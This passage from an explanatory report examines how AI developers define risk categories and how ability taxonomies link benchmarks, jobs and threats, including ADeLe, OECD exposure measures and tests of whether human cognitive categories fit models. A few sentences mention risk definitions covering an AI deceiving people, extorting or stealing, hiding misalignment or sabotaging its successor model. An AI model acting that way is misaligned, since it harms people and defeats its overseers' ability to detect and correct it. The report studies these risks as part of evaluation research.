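On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares that it had met this threshold. It based the conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. It could do so because the policy includes the words "or expect". If the policy had required an observed doubling, the warning would have come later, perhaps after the faster research had already produced a more dangerous model.

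Under the policy, any model that meets the threshold counts as "highly capable". If Anthropic's published risk report on such a model leaves out so much that outsiders can't properly judge its conclusions, at least one external reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment, including whether the removals were reasonable. Anthropic also promises to delay development as needed if it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. A delay is therefore unlikely in a close race.

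In this case, the category worked well if its purpose was to force a company to disclose an uncomfortable fact and let outsiders examine it, but less well if its purpose was to slow the company down. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish article that draws on the Financial Times, reported that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI development, and its chair Max Tegmark condemned Anthropic for racing toward AI that can build itself. A general score for coding or reasoning would have given them much less basis for that criticism.

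### Unimagined harms and movable borders

A list of harms can include only those that someone has thought of. After the events of August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, organizes its safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to release, instead of by harm. This makes it easier to deal with any kind of problem a model causes before release.

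Developers have some answers to this problem. OpenAI keeps a second list of "research categories", which it studies without treating them as established risks, and the EU Code requires developers to look for systemic risks beyond the four it names. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, treats the adequacy of its list of pathways to disaster as a claim that needs defending. This is better than leaving the assumption unstated, because critics can look for pathways that Anthropic missed. But all these answers depend on people imagining what could go wrong. Broad ability tests are a useful supplement because they would show a sudden improvement in planning, for example, even if nobody had thought of a way to misuse it.

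Harm categories also tend to mix capability with propensity and use. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI requires that a system be moderately capable of acting independently and deceiving people, and also that people rely heavily on it and give it access to sensitive assets. The same model could therefore cross the threshold at one company and not at another. OpenAI defines loss of control partly by what a model does, including conduct that would be a crime if a person did it, such as extortion or theft, but its levels for that risk mostly describe what a model can do. A monitor who saw only that the risk had risen wouldn't know whether the model had become more capable, less well behaved or more widely used.

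Considering capabilities and tendencies together is reasonable for deciding what to do. When people misuse a model, they supply the bad intentions, so a developer can concentrate on capability. When a model might act against its developer, the danger depends on both its capabilities and its tendencies. For example, a model poses little threat of sabotaging its successor unless it is both able and inclined to do so. The remedy is to record the two separately before combining them. The EU Code does this with its two lists, and Anthropic's risk report makes separate arguments that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. If the first argument fails as models improve, readers can see how much depends on the second.

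Letting developers define their own categories is harder to defend. A company has an interest in leaving out a category that would delay its products, and it can redefine one that it is about to reach. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for AI research and new weapons among the changes since its previous report. This isn't evidence of bad faith, and Anthropic later announced that it had met the updated research threshold. But an outsider who wants to compare risk over time has to check whether the category's definition has changed.

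Companies also differ on how large a harm must be to count. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which follows the law, includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion and killed nobody would qualify, but it would fall far short of the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm. Anthropic's policy refers to harms such as "fundamental destabilization of global systems" without giving figures.

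Developers can argue that they know their models best and can change a list much faster than a legislature can, which is valuable when capabilities change within months. But Anthropic itself thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough. Laws and official codes can at least set a minimum list. This has had some effect at OpenAI, which includes manipulation and loss of control in the framework it wrote for regulators but not in its own Tracked Categories. However, a developer can include a required category without saying much about it. OpenAI has set no levels for manipulation, so it could not conclude from any test result in that category that a model had become too manipulative to release.

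## Linking the schemes through a shared list of abilities

A regulator who requires tests for manipulation, an economist who studies sales jobs and a developer who runs a test of social reasoning all need to know how well AI can work out what another person believes and wants. They file their results under three different headings, so none of them can easily use what the others find. If they also recorded how much of this ability each test, job or threat requires, all three could use the same result. Monitors could then keep their own categories and translate between them through a shared list of abilities.

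In the earlier example, a rater might record that repairing the training run demands a lot of logical reasoning and knowledge of computer science, but no social understanding. Raters could draw up the same kind of profile for a benchmark item, a nurse's duty or a step in a cyberattack. A monitor who knew an AI system's level in each ability could then compare those levels with any of these profiles.

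### Two matrices between benchmarks and jobs

*Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2021) presents an early version of this link. It connects 59 work tasks, taken from worker surveys and O*NET, to 328 AI benchmarks through the 14 abilities on Hernández-Orallo and Vold's list.

The shared list of abilities is necessary because work tasks and AI benchmarks have little in common. Work tasks include motivating subordinates and lifting people, while benchmarks include Atari games and poker. But a program that plays games well needs memory, learning and planning, which are also useful at work. Linking tasks to benchmarks through these abilities can therefore show that AI research is relevant to a task even if nobody has yet built an AI application for it.

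Tolan and colleagues use two matrices, or tables of numbers. $U$ shows which abilities each task needs, and $R$ shows which abilities each benchmark tests. They combine these with a measure of research activity on each benchmark. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the tasks are advising a customer and checking an invoice, and the abilities are language, social understanding and quantitative reasoning. The benchmarks are a translation test (50% of research activity), stories about people with false beliefs (10%) and arithmetic word problems (40%).

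$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 50 \\ 10 \\ 40 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first row of $U$ means that advising a customer depends half on language and half on social understanding. The first row of $R$ means that all three benchmarks require language. Multiplying $R$ by $b$ gives the share of research activity that involves each ability, and multiplying the result by $U$ gives a score for each task:

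$$R\,b = \begin{pmatrix} 100 \\ 10 \\ 40 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad U\,(R\,b) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 10 \\ 0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 40 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 55 \\ 70 \end{pmatrix}$$

Checking invoices scores higher, although no benchmark contains an invoice. Someone who wanted AI to give better advice could also use the calculation in reverse to see that social understanding is the neglected ability and that the false-belief stories test it.

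The scores measure research activity, not what AI can do. Tolan and colleagues chose this measure because performance on different benchmarks improves in jumps that are hard to compare, and they acknowledge that a busy field may not lead to progress. $U$ and $R$ also record only whether an ability matters, not how much of it a task requires. Adding two numbers and proving a theorem both need quantitative reasoning, but at very different levels, so a monitor who wants to predict success also needs to know the level each task demands.

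### How ADeLe measures an ability

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", adds them. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, adapted seven of the 14 abilities, divided some of them further and added scales for knowledge. Their method has five steps:

1. Write 18 rating guides, or rubrics. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge such as the natural sciences. The last two cover other things that make an item hard, namely how unusual it is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (level 5 or above), with three example items for every level.
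2. Rate the items. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. It also rated how hard each answer is to guess, since multiple-choice items give a model some chance of succeeding by luck.
3. Run an AI model on all the items and record which ones it gets right.
4. Take one scale at a time and, at each level, keep only the items that don't have a higher demand on any other scale. Otherwise a model might fail a "level 2 reasoning" item because it lacked level 5 knowledge of chemistry.
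5. Fit a curve to the model's success rate at each level.

The curve has the same form as Epoch AI's formula for benchmark scores, with an item's demand level in place of a benchmark's difficulty. A model's ability is the demand level at which it should succeed half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences, so it should get about half of the items at that level right, more of the easier ones and fewer of the harder ones.

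An ability defined this way depends much less on the mix of items than an average score does. Llama answered 62% of the items on its natural science curve correctly. If a test designer included 500 copies of every level 5 item, Llama's average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would stay the same. Unlike a score on Epoch AI's index, this ability also doesn't depend on how other models performed.

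The method has trouble with very strong models because they may succeed more than half the time even on the hardest items, which puts the 50% point beyond the data. To extend the curve, Zhou and colleagues assume that every model would fail at an imaginary level 20, and they give this assumption half the total weight in the fit. An ability of 7 therefore depends partly on this assumption. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, already answered 84% of the items correctly, so the battery has little room left to measure the models of late 2026. Zhou and colleagues propose adding harder items and a second rubric that splits level 5+ into levels 5 to 10+.

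### What the benchmarks turned out to demand

Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to check the benchmarks themselves for two faults. A benchmark lacks *specificity* if its items demand abilities other than the one it is meant to measure. It lacks *sensitivity* if its demands on the intended ability cover too narrow a range to separate weak models from strong ones.

They found both faults often. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on nearly every other ability except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. Three tests of reasoning about time had a narrow range of demands. Most benchmarks required no spatial reasoning or understanding of other minds, so even a large improvement in either would barely have affected their scores.

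Tests with the same label can also make very different demands on models. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another. These different demands may explain Desai and colleagues' finding that tests with the same label often rank models differently. Sorting items by demand instead of by benchmark would let someone take the logic items from several tests and leave out those that depend mostly on specialist knowledge.

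Part of a benchmark score has little to do with any mental ability. An item that requires ten correct simple additions is harder than an item that requires one, but it doesn't require better arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues found they could predict success fairly well from just three properties of an item: how unusual it is, how long it takes and how hard it is to guess. Someone tracking reasoning should therefore try to keep these properties constant when replacing an old test.

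### Predicting success on unseen tasks

For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical program, to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would succeed. They compared it with a language model trained on the text of the questions and with a program that used a simpler numerical summary of the words. The random forest trained in four seconds on a laptop chip, while the language model needed 300 hours on a graphics processor.

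The results use a measure called AUROC. Pick one item that the model solved and one that it failed. AUROC is the probability that the program rated success as more likely on the solved item. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. These are averages over the 15 models, with more accurate models counting for more:

| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Word summary |
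|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Items from unseen tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Items from unseen benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The bottom row matters most for linking schemes, because a real job or threat will differ from the benchmarks at least as much as the benchmarks differ from each other. The ratings clearly carry over better than the alternatives, but they lose much of their accuracy. The drop was largest for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. For o1, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unseen benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to a shortage of hard and varied items. That is plausible, but testing it requires a better battery.

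Microsoft says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. That figure matches the AUROC of 0.88 for predicting GPT-4o's performance, but AUROC isn't the percentage of correct predictions, and the 0.88 applies to new items from familiar tasks. On unseen benchmarks, the AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.83.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the program needed so many narrow scales. They merged each of four groups into a single scale: the five for knowledge, the three for metacognition, the two for language, and the two for quantitative and logical reasoning. Each merged scale took the highest rating from its group. This left 11 broad scales, including the one for guessing, instead of 18 narrow scales plus guessing.

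| Ratings used | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 narrow dimensions plus guessing | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| 11 broad dimensions | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
| 6 selected narrow dimensions | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |

The narrow scales improved prediction slightly on familiar tasks and hardly at all on unseen benchmarks, so prediction alone gives little reason to prefer 18 scales to 11. They may still be worth having, because a monitor can do more about a failure after learning that the model lacked knowledge of chemistry than after learning only that it lacked knowledge.

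A comparison with a much cruder method is more worrying. In the supplement to the *Nature* version of their paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to give each item a single difficulty rating from 1 to 5. On unseen benchmarks, this rating reached an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.75 for the full set of ratings. For two of the four reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the single rating did slightly better. What carried over to new benchmarks may therefore have been mostly a general sense of which questions are hard.

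The random forest also never uses the ability scores; it learns directly from an item's ratings and a model's past successes. When Zhou and colleagues instead used a fixed formula to compare each model's abilities with each item's demands, the average AUROC was 0.76 at best, well below the 0.84 that the random forest achieved on familiar tasks. The formula is a closer test of whether a monitor can predict success directly from these two profiles, and its results show that the profiles are informative but leave out a good deal.

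### From abilities back to jobs

The OECD has linked its nine capability indicators to occupations. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) compares what each occupation requires with what AI can do, and expresses the difference as an AI Capability Gap index. A small gap means high potential exposure to AI. The index covers roughly 900 occupations, according to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026).

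Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative support has the smallest total gap. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* gives scores for several other groups, including 2.0 for production work, 2.6 for sales, 5.8 for legal work and 6.4 for community and social services. The OECD stresses that these figures don't predict job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and employers' decisions.

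The measure is easy to update in principle, because a new rating for AI's language ability would change the gap for every job that needs language. But an outdated rating affects just as many jobs. If AI has moved up a level in problem solving and nobody has changed the rating, every occupation that requires more problem solving than the old rating will look further from AI's reach than it is. The total gap can also hide a serious obstacle, because a small total could mean that AI falls slightly short in several abilities or far short in one that the job can't do without.

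Someone also has to judge what hundreds of occupations require. The OECD has proposed asking job experts about a representative sample, then using AI and statistical methods to extend their judgments to all the occupations and tasks in O*NET and its European counterpart. This would save a great deal of work, but most of the requirements would be estimated rather than judged directly by experts.

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, August 2026) surveyed 410 workers in six occupational domains, including warehouse work, data and programming, and hospitality and sales. Each worker chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18. For each activity, they designed a "robot helper" by dividing 100 points among the five abilities it would need most.

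To measure the AI side, Prunty and colleagues adapted ADeLe's approach to their own list of 18 abilities. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rated nearly 20,000 benchmark items on these abilities. Their ratings barely agreed on two abilities, so the researchers dropped those. They then merged the remaining 16 into eight, because many almost always occurred together in the items. The eight include language, memory for facts, social cognition, and planning and mental simulation of actions.

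A system's suitability for an activity is a weighted geometric mean:

$$S = \theta_1^{w_1} \times \theta_2^{w_2} \times \dots \times \theta_n^{w_n}$$

Here $\theta$ is the system's level in an ability and $w$ is that ability's share of the workers' points. Suppose an activity depends equally on language and planning. A system with levels of 16 and 4 scores 8, while one with 9 and 9 scores 9. An ordinary average would put the first system ahead, 10 to 9. A weak ability lowers the geometric mean more than it lowers an ordinary average, which makes sense when a worker needs both abilities.

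The six systems had similar strengths and weaknesses, generally doing best on memory for facts, language and social cognition, and worst on planning, reasoning about actions and keeping track of objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, and the order of the others changed little, largely because workers gave most activities similar weights. The matching therefore helped little in choosing a system, though it could help more when systems have less similar profiles. The study isn't a fair comparison of developers, because its three OpenAI models were all small versions.

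Prunty and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation, which is that workers rated how *important* each ability is to an activity, not how much of it the activity requires. Language may be equally important for answering a routine complaint and for negotiating a merger, but the negotiation requires a much higher level of it. The scores can help an organization decide which uses of AI to try first, but they can't show whether a system will succeed.

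### Where the links can fail

A mistake anywhere in the chain affects everything after it. In the matrix example, suppose a rater wrongly records that the translation test requires social understanding. The share of research activity involving that ability then rises from 10% to 60%, and the score for advising customers rises from 55 to 80, which moves it above invoice checking. With hundreds of benchmarks, random mistakes should partly cancel out, but a misunderstanding that affects every rating of an ability won't.

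Shared misunderstandings are a particular concern when language models do the rating. The evidence for ADeLe is partly reassuring. On a sample of items, GPT-4o's ratings agreed with the consensus of five people at 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.7 is the usual standard for good agreement. Zhou and colleagues also got almost the same predictive power with DeepSeek-V3 as the rater. But five people are a small group to judge everything from chemistry to law, and the two language models may share some mistakes.

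In the workplace study, the reliability of ratings seemed to depend heavily on the ability being rated. The correlation between the two models' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.81 for the 16 abilities that Prunty and colleagues kept. It was at most 0.09 for the two they dropped, which were attention with self-control and prospective memory (remembering to do something later).

Dropping the two abilities was reasonable, since ratings that are close to random can't measure an ability. However, workers had given the two about 7% of the points. An assistant that forgets to send scheduled reminders could do badly at administrative work, but neither its profile nor the job's profile would now show the problem.

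If the shared list omits an ability, that ability drops out of both schemes it links, and this can produce a misleading score, which is worse than a missing one. If the matrix example had no category for social understanding, advising customers would seem to depend on language alone. Its score would rise from 55 to 100, and the task that AI research had neglected most would appear to be the most exposed.

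ADeLe's first version has large gaps of this kind. It covers only text, and it has no separate scales for planning, memory, vision or hearing, all of which are on Tolan and colleagues' list. Planning is also on the EU Code's list of capabilities that could contribute to systemic risks. A monitor who relied on ADeLe alone could miss a major improvement in an AI agent's ability to carry out a long project. Prunty and colleagues include planning, but they test it mostly with written problems and without the tools and stored notes that working agents use.

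The link to harm is the least developed. Microsoft suggests that ADeLe could help with security audits, and a European framework already builds on it, but none of the four projects described here rates the steps of an attack. Someone could rate those steps with the same rubrics, and the resulting profile might show which abilities a novice lacks and a model could supply. But a list of abilities can replace only part of a harm category, because developers would still need to analyze obstacles other than ability, such as access to materials.

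Researchers could test whether the links are reliable by making predictions in advance. They would choose real work tasks and tests of dangerous capabilities from outside the original battery, have people and language models rate the demands, and publish predictions for AI systems that nobody has tested yet. Prunty and colleagues likewise call for comparisons with what happens when organizations use the systems. The predictions should clearly beat simpler ones based on either a single difficulty rating for each task or a general capability score for each system. They should also be accurate for particular abilities. If a new model improves only in planning, its success should rise mainly on tasks that demand a lot of planning. If it rises equally on all tasks of similar difficulty, the separate ability ratings mostly measure overall difficulty, and a monitor shouldn't use them to infer from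 a benchmark result that a model can do a job or carry out an attack.

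## Whether categories drawn from people fit machines

Ability profiles can predict what an AI system will do only if skills that go together in people also go together in machines. Occupational lists depend on the same assumption, and the uneven abilities of AI systems give some reason to doubt it.

Whether human categories fit machines matters more for some uses than for others. If a monitor uses "memory" and "vision" only as headings for filing results, the categories just have to be clear. But a monitor who tests a model on three memory tasks and concludes that it will do well on a fourth is assuming that all four depend on the same thing inside the model. Most criticism of human categories concerns this inference.

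### Skills too common to list

Because factor analysis relies on differences between people, it misses any skill that everyone has. If 1,000 adults all count the mugs in a photograph correctly, for example, their scores can't correlate with scores on any other test. This matters little to psychologists, who mostly want to tell people apart, but it means their lists of abilities can leave out almost anything that every healthy adult can do.

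The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* notes that human taxonomies leave out skills such as finding a way through a complicated physical environment, understanding basic language and knowing the basic rules of the world. Research on animals, young children and neuropsychology has produced lists of such skills, which the OECD recommends adding to any framework for assessing AI. Human taxonomies also barely cover some things that AI does well, such as generating realistic images.

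The missing skills may be the hardest ones for machines. *Moravec's paradox* is the observation that AI often does poorly at what people find easy and well at what they find difficult. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) draws on an evolutionary explanation. Evolution has had far longer to perfect seeing and moving than mathematics, so nearly everyone is good at the older skills, while people differ widely in the recent ones. If this is right, factor analysis is best at detecting the abilities that AI acquires most easily. The explanation is plausible but hard to test directly.

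### An exam of easy questions

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested leading models on elementary skills. They started from embarrassing AI mistakes shared on social media, and sorted a pilot set of 500 questions into 23 skills, such as counting objects, reordering a list and seeing where an arrow points. The finished exam has 544 questions covering 20 of these skills. Each question had to be simple to explain and solvable without expertise, and it had to seem absurd for a strong model to get it wrong. At least one model from a small panel also had to fail it at least once in four tries.

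The questions come in families of four, and those within a family differ only in details such as names or layout. Four people tried one question from each family without a calculator or other tools, and a family stayed in the exam only if at least three of them succeeded. They typically needed about a minute.

The top five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then applied a much stricter standard, which required a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. The same five models met it for an average of 86% of families, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, met it for 92.4%. A system that was right 99% of the time and made random mistakes would get all 16 answers right for only about 85% of families.

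Nobody tested people the same way. They were right 91% of the time on the questions they tried, and if their mistakes had also been random, they would have given 16 correct answers in a row only about 21% of the time. The exam therefore doesn't show that people are more reliable than the best models. It is more informative about which mistakes each makes. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the models' wrong answers, and most of these errors were misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in models.

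Models tended to do better on skills where people did worse, with a correlation of −0.64 between their accuracy across 19 skills. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the hardest skills for models but among the easiest for people. The two groups answered overlapping but different sets of questions, so only the order of the skills by accuracy is comparable. The exam also overstates how often models fail at everyday tasks, because it consists of questions that a model had already got wrong. However, 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so those models' failures didn't affect which questions were chosen.

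One of the results supports the familiar human distinction between seeing and symbolic reasoning. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer before answering, the share of mathematical and symbolic families it passed under the strict standard rose from 55% to 98%, while its share of visual families rose only from 67% to 70%. The two abilities apparently depend on different things in this model.

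The narrower categories fit the models less well. A model that failed one question in a family was only slightly more likely to fail the other three, although they required the same skill. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5% of families, compared with the 77.4% expected if its failures on the four questions had been unrelated. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which produced 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three questions together produced 11. A label such as "spatial reasoning" would have done little to help a monitor predict which question models would fail.

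### When the same test measures something else

Adding basic skills to a human taxonomy would fill the gaps, but a test that measures one thing in people may still measure something else in a model. Psychologists face the same issue when they compare groups of people. Suppose two students are equally good at arithmetic, but one is still learning English. If the native speaker does better on a word problem, the test partly measures English, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean weaker arithmetic.

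A test has *measurement invariance* if people with the same level of the ability have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to:

$$P(\text{score} \le x \mid \text{ability}, \text{group}) = P(\text{score} \le x \mid \text{ability})$$

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specifically for AI. They argue that a model's score on a human test has no established meaning until somebody has checked for invariance, that is, whether the test measures the same thing in models as in people. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot had died. They don't claim to have proved that models lack intelligence or personality.

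Digit span, a common memory test, shows how this can happen with an ability. A person hears a list of digits and repeats it, forward or backward. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave a written version to 54 open-weight models and compared the results with published human data. The models repeated nine digits forward with 75% accuracy, against 33% for people, but three digits backward with only 61%, against 96% for people. A person who could hold nine digits in mind would have no trouble reversing three. But the digits stay in a model's input, so repeating them forward requires copying rather than memory. The difference was smaller among the nine largest models, but a forward score would still be poor evidence of memory in the psychological sense.

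Most direct checks of invariance have used personality tests, which concern propensities rather than capabilities. In an example from Sühr and colleagues, the trait of open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variation in a human sample's answers to a questionnaire item about being inventive, but only about 6% of the variation across 100 sets of answers from GPT-4. In an earlier paper, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) did not find the five human personality factors in the answers of several early models.

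In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) attribute 81% to 90% of the differences between models on personality tests to a tendency to favor one end of the answer scale, compared with 9% to 16% of the differences between people. The tests contain pairs of opposed statements, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool." People who agree with the first kind tend to disagree with the second, and for neuroticism the correlation between the two was −0.82 in a human sample of about 21,000. Across 56 models it was +0.68, because models that agreed with one kind tended to agree with the other. The tendency was weaker in more capable models but didn't disappear.

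Ability tests have right answers, so agreeing with everything won't raise a score in the same way. There is less evidence about them, but it suggests a similar conclusion. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, compared the answers of 18 models with those of human test takers on multiple-choice questions in three school subjects. The correlations were generally modest, though higher for reading comprehension. Questions are evidently hard for models for somewhat different reasons than they are for students.

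How a tester collects answers can also change which ability a model seems to lack. Hou and colleagues tested metacognition by asking models how confident they were in their answers. People's stated confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing. For 41 of the models, stated confidence reached only 0.57, but the probabilities that the models internally assigned to the possible answers reached 0.76. A monitor who relied on stated confidence would have recorded a weakness in metacognition, when the models had useful information about their own accuracy but reported it badly.

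Hou and colleagues also made the most direct test of whether human groupings of tasks help predict models' scores. They used 13 tasks in five groups: working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, social reasoning and metacognition. They first predicted how an unseen family of models would score on one task from its general level on the other 12, then checked whether giving extra weight to tasks from the same group improved the prediction. The extra weight reduced the error by only 3%, which could easily be chance. When they tried every possible way to divide the tasks into groups of the same sizes, about 15% did at least as well as the psychologists' grouping.

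The test was sensitive enough to detect groups as distinct as those in one human sample. In simulated data with such groups, the psychologists' division ranked in the top 5% in 97 of 100 runs. But the result is still far from final, because the direct comparison of models with people was inconclusive, the test included no closed models, and 13 tasks rewritten as text can represent only a small part of human ability.

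### The case for the human map

No other set of categories is nearly as broad as those drawn from people. *Humanity's First Exam* has only 20 elementary categories, and Schaal's index reuses O*NET's list of tasks. Even ADeLe's scales derive partly from human psychology. A monitor who rejected everything derived from people would have to start with little more than a few known failures.

Categories drawn from human abilities also suit the world in which AI has to work. People designed offices, roads, forms and courtrooms for other people, so the demands on an AI system there reflect human abilities, however the system meets them. Someone who wants to know whether AI can run a hotel reception has to ask whether it can understand a guest's accent and remember a complaint from the previous night, even if those two abilities turn out to be one ability in the model, or several.

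There is some reason to expect models to resemble people internally too. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that internet text records the results of human thinking, such as political arguments and mathematical reasoning. A model that gets better at predicting this text also gets better at reproducing those results, though it may do so in a very different way. Kearns warns against assuming that a model's behavior will match intuitions about people.

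Supporters of human categories claim less than their critics sometimes suggest. Neither Burnell and colleagues nor Hendrycks and colleagues present their categories as final. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can be useful for ranking models, but object to treating a model's rank as a measurement of a human trait.

These are good reasons to keep human abilities as headings and to add the basic skills they leave out, but much weaker reasons to infer an untested skill from a tested one. A monitor can safely report that a model scored 90% on a set of memory tasks. Saying that the model "has a good memory" is a prediction about its performance on untested tasks, and there is little evidence to support such predictions in AI.

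### Starting from the machine

Statistical groupings of models' own scores have shifted when researchers analyzed different or additional models. In *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), the first three factors stayed much the same across subsets of models, but the fifth and sixth changed a great deal. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found only one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

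Schaal instead sorts tasks by what should make them hard or easy for machines in general. The index covers over 19,000 O*NET tasks and uses four factors:

- **Performance variance:** how much people differ in how well they do the task, as a sign of how recently the skill evolved
- **Data abundance:** how much material exists for training AI on the task
- **Tacit knowledge:** how far the task depends on experience or intuition that people can't easily put into words
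- **Algorithmic gap:** whether the human brain has a built-in advantage over artificial neural networks, as it does in controlling the body

Three language models rated each task's exposure to automation from 0 to 2 on each factor. Schaal averaged the four ratings, then averaged over an occupation's tasks, counting core tasks twice. If an occupation has one core task with an average of 1.5 and one supplemental task with an average of 0.6, its score is

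$$\frac{2 \times 1.5 + 1 \times 0.6}{2 + 1} = 1.2$$

Online merchants and logistics analysts came out among the most exposed occupations, and riggers and power-line repairers among the least.

Unlike a list of abilities, these factors give a reason why a task is hard. Two tasks from unrelated jobs can share an obstacle, and removing it should make both easier. For example, if only a shortage of data keeps AI from reading old land records, a large new collection of scanned records should produce a sudden improvement. To use the index this way, a monitor would need the four ratings separately, because the average doesn't show which obstacle remains.

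Schaal hopes that an index based on theory will stay valid longer than one based on current models. That seems optimistic for data abundance, since AI companies can pay people to produce whatever data they lack. The ratings also need checking. Schaal didn't compare them directly with human ratings, and one of the three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated only about 60% of the tasks successfully. It also tended to give high scores to any job with "technician" in its title, which may explain why pharmacy technicians appear among the most exposed occupations.

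The occupation scores correlate at 0.72 with those of Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, who asked whether a language model could halve the time a task takes, and Schaal takes this as support for the method. But both indices rely on language models' judgments of the same O*NET tasks, and the models may share mistakes. The tasks also still come from human occupations, so the index leaves out work that only a machine would do. Epoch AI's warning that AI may do research in unfamiliar ways applies here too.

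*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) describes a way to search for capabilities without a fixed list. Unlike EvalTree, which can only sort existing questions, this method generates new tasks. One model, called the scientist, proposes a family of tasks and names the capability they are meant to test, such as basic string manipulation. It then writes specific tasks and instructions for a second model, called the subject, to attempt. An automated judge can mark open-ended answers, on the reasoning that recognizing a good solution is often easier than producing one. The scientist uses the results to propose further tasks, looking for surprising successes or failures.

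This kind of search could find a strength or weakness that nobody had thought to look for. But the scientist model was trained mostly on human writing, so the tests it proposes may resemble the lists it is supposed to improve on. If the same model acts as scientist, subject and judge, the search may also miss that model's blind spots. Two searches may produce different categories, which would make it hard to track trends. A monitor could use the method to find candidate categories, then give each useful one a fixed definition and test it in the ordinary way.

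### What would settle the matter

Researchers could settle much of the dispute with a larger version of Hou and colleagues' prediction test. They would collect several hundred tasks, including elementary visual ones, and group them by human ability, by Schaal's obstacles, by categories found by an automated search, and at random. They would then test how well each grouping predicts a new family of models' performance on tasks those models haven't attempted. Human categories would be worth using if they predicted performance clearly better than both the random groups and a prediction based on the model's general level. The test would have to include the leading closed models, since some differences between models and people shrink as models get larger.

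Finding enough independent models would be difficult. Sühr and colleagues note in *Position* that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are variants of very few originals. Twenty versions of one model provide much less information than twenty people, which is why Hou and colleagues held out whole model families at a time. Researchers would also have to allow for model size, because Kearns found that the main factor behind models' scores often just reflects size, which can hide finer structure.

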